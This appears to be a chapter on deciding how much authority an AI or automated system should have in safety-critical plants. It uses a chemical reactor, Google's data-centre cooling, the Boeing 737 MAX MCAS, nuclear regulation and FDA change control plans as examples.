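The answer could change if a threshold did not work. For example, a contaminated delivery of feed might make the reaction speed up so fast that cutting the feed at 100 °C is too late. A model might recognise the problem earlier from the pattern of readings. The company should first consider testing each delivery, lowering the threshold, tripping on the rate of temperature rise or keeping less material in the vessel. If none of these worked, it would have a real argument for using the model, and Adelard's constrained category describes the case it would have to make.

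### A second trip that can only shut the plant down

The company could instead keep the ordinary trip and add the model as a second one. Either could cut off the feed, but the model could not hold the feed valve open, change the 100 °C threshold or reset the ordinary trip. Engineers can enforce this with a relay that the model can only open, and an inspector can check the relay without understanding the model.

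If an AI trip has a conventional backup, a missed demand by the model leaves the plant as safe as it was without the model. Adelard places this arrangement in an easier category than constrained safety-critical use, but notes that the model still needs some assurance because false alarms cause outages.

Unnecessary shutdowns can also cause accidents, since each one leads to a restart. Suppose trip failures cause 0.0005 bursts a year, contaminated feed causes another 0.0005 that the ordinary trip can't prevent, and one extra restart in 10,000 ends in a burst. Suppose too that the model has its own instruments and valve and catches eight in ten of the events that get past the ordinary trip.

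| Arrangement | Trip failures | Contaminated feed | Extra restarts | Bursts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trip alone | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | None | 0.0010 |
| Ordinary trip and a second ordinary trip | Almost none | 0.0005 | None | 0.0005 |
| Ordinary trip and a model, one false shutdown a year | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Ordinary trip and a model, eight false shutdowns a year | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 0.0010 |

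With one false shutdown a year, the model does better than a second ordinary trip. With three a year the two are equal, and with eight the model provides no benefit. The company can measure the false shutdown rate before it connects the model by recording when the model would have acted. Three years without a false alarm would support a claim that the rate is no more than one a year.

The eight-in-ten figure is much harder to support because the records contain few or no contaminated deliveries. The company's target is 0.0005 bursts a year, and the ordinary trip alone no longer meets it. If the company counts on the model to meet the target, the model becomes the only protection against contaminated feed and needs the highest grade for that hazard, even though the ordinary trip is still in place. Testing the deliveries would let the company meet the target without giving the model any credit.

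The model could also cause harm by changing what people do. Operators who know it is monitoring the reactor may wait for it to act instead of shutting the reactor down themselves, and a manager may decide to test the ordinary trip less often. The company can avoid the second problem by keeping the test interval it used before adding the model.

This design works only if the process is safer when stopped. Even the chemical plant meets that condition only approximately, as the restart column shows. A car that brakes hard on a motorway because of a false alarm may be hit from behind.

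## Moving a system from one grade to another

A grade describes one use of a model at one time. The chemical company can make it outdated by a formal decision, such as letting the forecasting model move the temperature target instead of only recommending one. A grade can also become outdated without anyone deciding to change it. Operators may come to accept nearly every recommendation, so that the advice has the effect of an action even though it is still listed as advice in the manual. If technicians take the trip out of service for a week, a loss of control that would have caused a shutdown can burst the vessel. A retrained model may fail on inputs that the old one handled, so the old tests no longer apply. Adelard points out that retraining on operating data can also make failures on unfamiliar inputs less likely.

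The company should therefore review the grade on fixed dates, as well as whenever someone asks for more authority.

### Google's data-centre cooling

Data centres use a lot of electricity to run the fans, pumps and chillers that cool their servers. In 2016 Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind introduced a system of neural networks that recommended settings for this equipment. Data-centre managers decided whether to follow each recommendation, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). DeepMind reported a 40 per cent reduction in the cooling bill.

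In August 2018 Google announced that the system now controlled the cooling directly at several data centres. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018), the system collects readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. The networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system sends back the combination with the lowest predicted use that satisfies its safety constraints.

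The request for direct control came from the operators, who found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. That is a good reason to want automation, but it isn't evidence that automation is safe. For safety Google relied on checks around the model:

- The system discards any action in which it has low confidence.
- It compares the chosen actions with a list of constraints that the operators wrote.
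- The control system at the data centre checks the instructions again, against its own constraints.
- Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the ordinary on-site rules then take over.
- Google restricted the system to a narrower operating range than it might eventually use, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

The local check is probably the most valuable, because unlike the confidence estimate it doesn't depend on the software that chose the action.

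According to the company's own figures, energy use per unit of cooling was 12 per cent below its historical baseline when direct control began and about 30 per cent below it nine months later. Part of the improvement may be seasonal, because cooling takes less energy in cold weather and the figures cover less than a full year.

Later trials by Google's researchers covered other equipment. Nevena Lazic and colleagues reported in *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control* (2018) that a learning controller could regulate temperature and airflow on a server floor after a few hours of exploration. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Jerry Luo and colleagues reported savings of about 9 and 13 per cent in live experiments at two facilities with the building-equipment company Trane Technologies. The buildings differ from Google's data centres,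 but these figures are safer for another company to plan with than 30 or 40 per cent.

MIT Technology Review wrote that the algorithm managed the cooling "all by itself". Its authority was supervisory because operators could step in, although nobody could have reviewed every action. Giving it more authority was reasonable mainly because a failure would do little physical harm. An overheating server can slow down or switch itself off, which costs money and interrupts services. On the three nuclear regulators' chart, the system moved from region one to region two. Google could accept mistakes in service and learn from them, which the owner of a reactor's safety system can't do.

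### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS used written rules, not machine learning.

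In March 2016, a year before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft, test pilots found that it handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to deal with this. The majority staff of the House Transportation Committee, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), and the NTSB, in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), describe the two versions:

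| | Original design | After March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest stabiliser movement per activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Speeds at which it could act | Higher speeds | Lower speeds as well |
| Conditions for acting | High angle of attack and high G-force | High angle of attack |
| Boeing's hazard rating for unintended activation | Major | Major |

The limit rose more than fourfold. MCAS read only one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, so removing the G-force condition also meant that a faulty sensor alone could now activate it.

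Investigators disagree about how Boeing reviewed the change. According to the NTSB, pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator and kept its rating at "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Boeing told the NTSB that these tests included movement to the full limit. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) reports that Indonesia's investigators found Boeing had considered only three seconds of movement, up to 0.81 degrees. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* states that Boeing did not repeat its safety assessments for the new logic.

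The stabiliser moves 0.81 degrees in three seconds, well short of the full limit of 2.5 degrees. At that rate, 0.27 degrees a second, it would reach 0.6 degrees in about two seconds and 2.5 degrees in about nine. Boeing expected a typical pilot to react in about four seconds, by which time the new version would have moved the stabiliser 1.1 degrees and would still be moving it. In a 2012 simulator session, one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing never reported this test result to the FAA.

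Even by the fullest account, Boeing's simulator tests covered the stabiliser movement but not the sensor failure that actually caused it. The faulty sensor would also have set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The Indonesian investigators found that Boeing hadn't considered repeated activations either, although MCAS could activate again five seconds after a pilot had corrected it.

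On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false reading, killing 157.

The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training told the inspector general that they did not, according to Courthouse News. Boeing says it told the FAA on numerous occasions. However, an international review panel found that nobody had updated the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment to describe the wider range. The information had not reached the people who could have changed the rating. The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) concluded that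 the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident.

The change would not have altered MCAS's grade on any of the authority scales described earlier, because MCAS acted without the pilots' approval both before and after it. Owners should therefore treat a wider limit, a removed condition or a new operating range as a promotion, even if the system keeps the same label. Boeing could have copied its own safer MCAS for a military refuelling aircraft, which used at least two sensors, acted once per activation, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the stick. The FAA (2022) later listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of MCAS's authority as separate safety issues.

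### Evidence for more authority

The easiest way to gather evidence is to run the model silently, so that it receives live readings but its outputs go into a file that the operators don't see. In the chemical plant, three months would yield about 2,190 hourly targets. The engineers could measure the forecast errors, count software crashes, and see how often the model proposed a target outside its limits. But if the coolant pump fails only once in several years, it probably won't fail during those three months.

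The engineers can also compare the model's targets with the operators'. The operators must choose theirs first, because if they follow the model's target, the two will agree whether or not it is right. If the targets agree within half a degree in 2,100 of the 2,190 hours, most of the useful information is in the other 90. Someone who doesn't know which target came from the model should judge those cases. Even then, nobody will have observed the effect of the model's target, because the plant followed only the operator's.

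A long record of successful advice has the same gap, and it is easier to overlook. Suppose the model makes 8,760 recommendations in a year, the operators reject 2 per cent of them, and the plant runs well. The record is evidence about the model and the operators together. If the model set the target itself, the plant would also follow the 175 or so recommendations that the operators rejected. Some of those rejections may have been mistakes, so following the recommendations could have been beneficial or dangerous, and the record does not show which.

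When a model acts, it also changes its own later inputs. Suppose a faulty model always proposes a target half a degree above the current one. In silent running, the operators hold the target at 80 °C and the model proposes 80.5 °C every hour, which looks harmless. Under automatic control, the target rises to 80.5 °C, then 81 °C, and reaches the 84 °C limit after eight hours. No amount of silent running would reveal this climb, but a simulator that let the model act might.

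A limited trial on the real plant tests the model directly. The engineers could let the model move the target between 79 and 81 °C during weekday shifts, with an operator present, and alternate weeks with and without it so that weather and production affect both sets of weeks. The trial would not cover conditions outside its limits, such as start-ups, nights and targets near 76 or 84 °C. People also tend to watch a trial more closely than they watch the same equipment a year later.

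A staged release extends the trial to a few more sites while the rest wait. Suppose a new version has a fault that appears on average once in five years of running at one plant. Six months of running would have about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it at one plant, and about 63 per cent at ten plants. If the company released the version to 200 plants at once, the fault would first appear after nine days on average, but all 200 would already be running the faulty version. Staging doesn't reveal damage that takes longer than the waiting period to appear, such as corrosion, or faults that depend on conditions found only at the later sites.

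### The order in the UK route map

Adelard wrote its route map of March 2026 under contract to the UK nuclear regulator, and it is not the regulator's policy. It proposes introducing simpler and less critical systems first:

| Stage | Why the risk may be acceptable | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal safety risk | The AI performs no safety function and can't interfere with one | Maintenance predictions; drawing attention to alarms |
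| Safety-related, but bounded | Limits and conventional monitors contain most failures | Limited control within hard limits; an AI trip with a conventional backup |
| Safety-related, and hard to bound | The consequences are low enough to tolerate, for example because a safe state exists | A neural network whose outputs a decision tree can veto |
| Constrained and safety-critical | The AI removes more risk than it adds, and the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable | A component whose failure would significantly affect a safety function |

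Adelard argues for this order because it limits the risk from new technology and lets the industry and the regulator learn before harder cases arrive. Research would proceed on all four stages at once, because questions such as how to build a safety case arise in each. Adelard also recommends working out methods for limited control before attempting full autonomy.

Only some of the experience gained at one grade carries over to another. A company that has run a maintenance predictor for three years has learned to manage data and updates, and its regulator has learned to assess them. But that experience provides no evidence about how a different model behaves when it controls a valve.

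The first stage also depends on the claim that the AI can't interfere with safety. This may be true of a model that proposes extra maintenance, but it isn't true in the earlier example, where reduced maintenance of the coolant pump made bursts ten times as frequent. Both models only give advice.

### Approving updates in advance

If every retrained version needed a new approval, owners would have a reason to keep outdated models in service. Since December 2022, US medical device law has instead let a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without applying again.

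In December 2024 the FDA finalised its guidance on plans for changing AI software in medical devices. It asks manufacturers to describe the intended changes, set out how they will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The changes should keep the device within its intended use, so a plan would not normally cover a move from advising a doctor to making the diagnosis alone.

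A plan for the chemical plant's model might allow yearly retraining on new records with the same inputs and the same type of network. Each version would have to meet a limit on forecast errors, pass a set of tests on simulated pump failures and run silently for two weeks, with the old version kept ready to restore. The plan would not allow new inputs, wider limits or control of the valve.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that an unsuitable version will pass a test. Suppose the engineers try 20 unsuitable versions on the same test, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The plan should therefore reserve fresh test data for the final candidate and require a record of every failed attempt.

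US nuclear plants have a broader rule for equipment changes. The operating company may make a change without prior approval unless, among other conditions, the change would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident or create the possibility of a new type of accident. This works for a replacement pump, but if nobody can list the ways a retrained model could fail, the company would struggle to show that neither condition applied unless independent limits contained every output.

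### When to take authority away

Reducing a model's authority should need less evidence than increasing it, because more failures can happen while regulators wait for proof. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for stopping unwanted stabiliser movement to their flight manuals, but MCAS could still move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated. An FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that, without a correction, the 737 MAX fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its life. Regulators grounded the aircraft only after a second crash.

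The chemical company should write down its triggers before it extends the model's authority. Any of these would be enough:

- The vessel reaches the trip threshold, or precursors such as high-temperature alarms become more frequent than the company expected.
- Feedstock, production rate or equipment moves outside the conditions in which the engineers tested the model.
- Someone changes or disconnects the trip, the limits or an instrument they depend on.
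- Forecast errors exceed a limit set in advance.
- The model's software acts outside its permission, even if it does no harm.
- Operators fail the drills on which the safety calculation relies.
- Another plant using the same model has an unexplained failure.

Even if the loop loses control only once in ten years on average, as assumed, there is about a one in ten chance of a loss in the first year, so one loss doesn't show that the assumed rate is wrong. Two losses in that year would be strong evidence that it is, since the chance of that is about one in 200. But the company shouldn't wait for a second loss, because going back to a fixed target only uses some extra energy.

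Ordinary code outside the model can respond to the triggers that instruments measure. For other triggers, a shift supervisor should be able to withdraw the model's authority without asking a manager, but restoring it should require a review. The lower grade also has to be safer in practice. If engineers suspect that the model is faulty, returning it to advice would leave operators reading faulty recommendations, so the engineers should remove it from the screen and hold the target at 80 °C. People must still have the skill to do any work that a downgrade returns to them.

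### From recommended to automatic targets in the plant

If the chemical company wants its model to set the target, its engineers first have to show that every target from 76 to 84 °C is safe in every operating mode in which the model will run. This includes checking whether long periods at 76 °C let unreacted feed build up. They then test the controller's limits on the target and on how fast it can change, check that the model's computer can't write to anything but the target, and confirm that the trip is still independent of the loop.

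If those checks succeed, a wrong target can't by itself burst the vessel, and the engineers mostly need evidence about whether the model is useful. They could hide its recommendations from the operators for three months and compare its targets with theirs, then run the limited trial between 79 and 81 °C. If the trial goes well, they could widen the range in steps over a year, to include the summer, when the cooling water is warmer.

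A year is too short to measure how often control is lost, but engineers can count smaller events. Suppose the vessel passes 86 °C about 20 times a year when operators set the target, or about five times in three months. If it did so 12 times in three months with the model setting the target, the engineers should return to the narrower range, because chance alone would produce 12 or more events in only about one such period in 180. The count would not warn of a sudden pump failure, which the trip must still handle.

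The company should decide before the trial how much energy the model has to save. If it saves almost nothing, there is no reason to extend its authority, even if it behaves safely.

Letting the model set targets at night with nobody in the control room would be another promotion. The company could allow it only if the limits, the ordinary controller and the trip met the safety target without credit for an operator.
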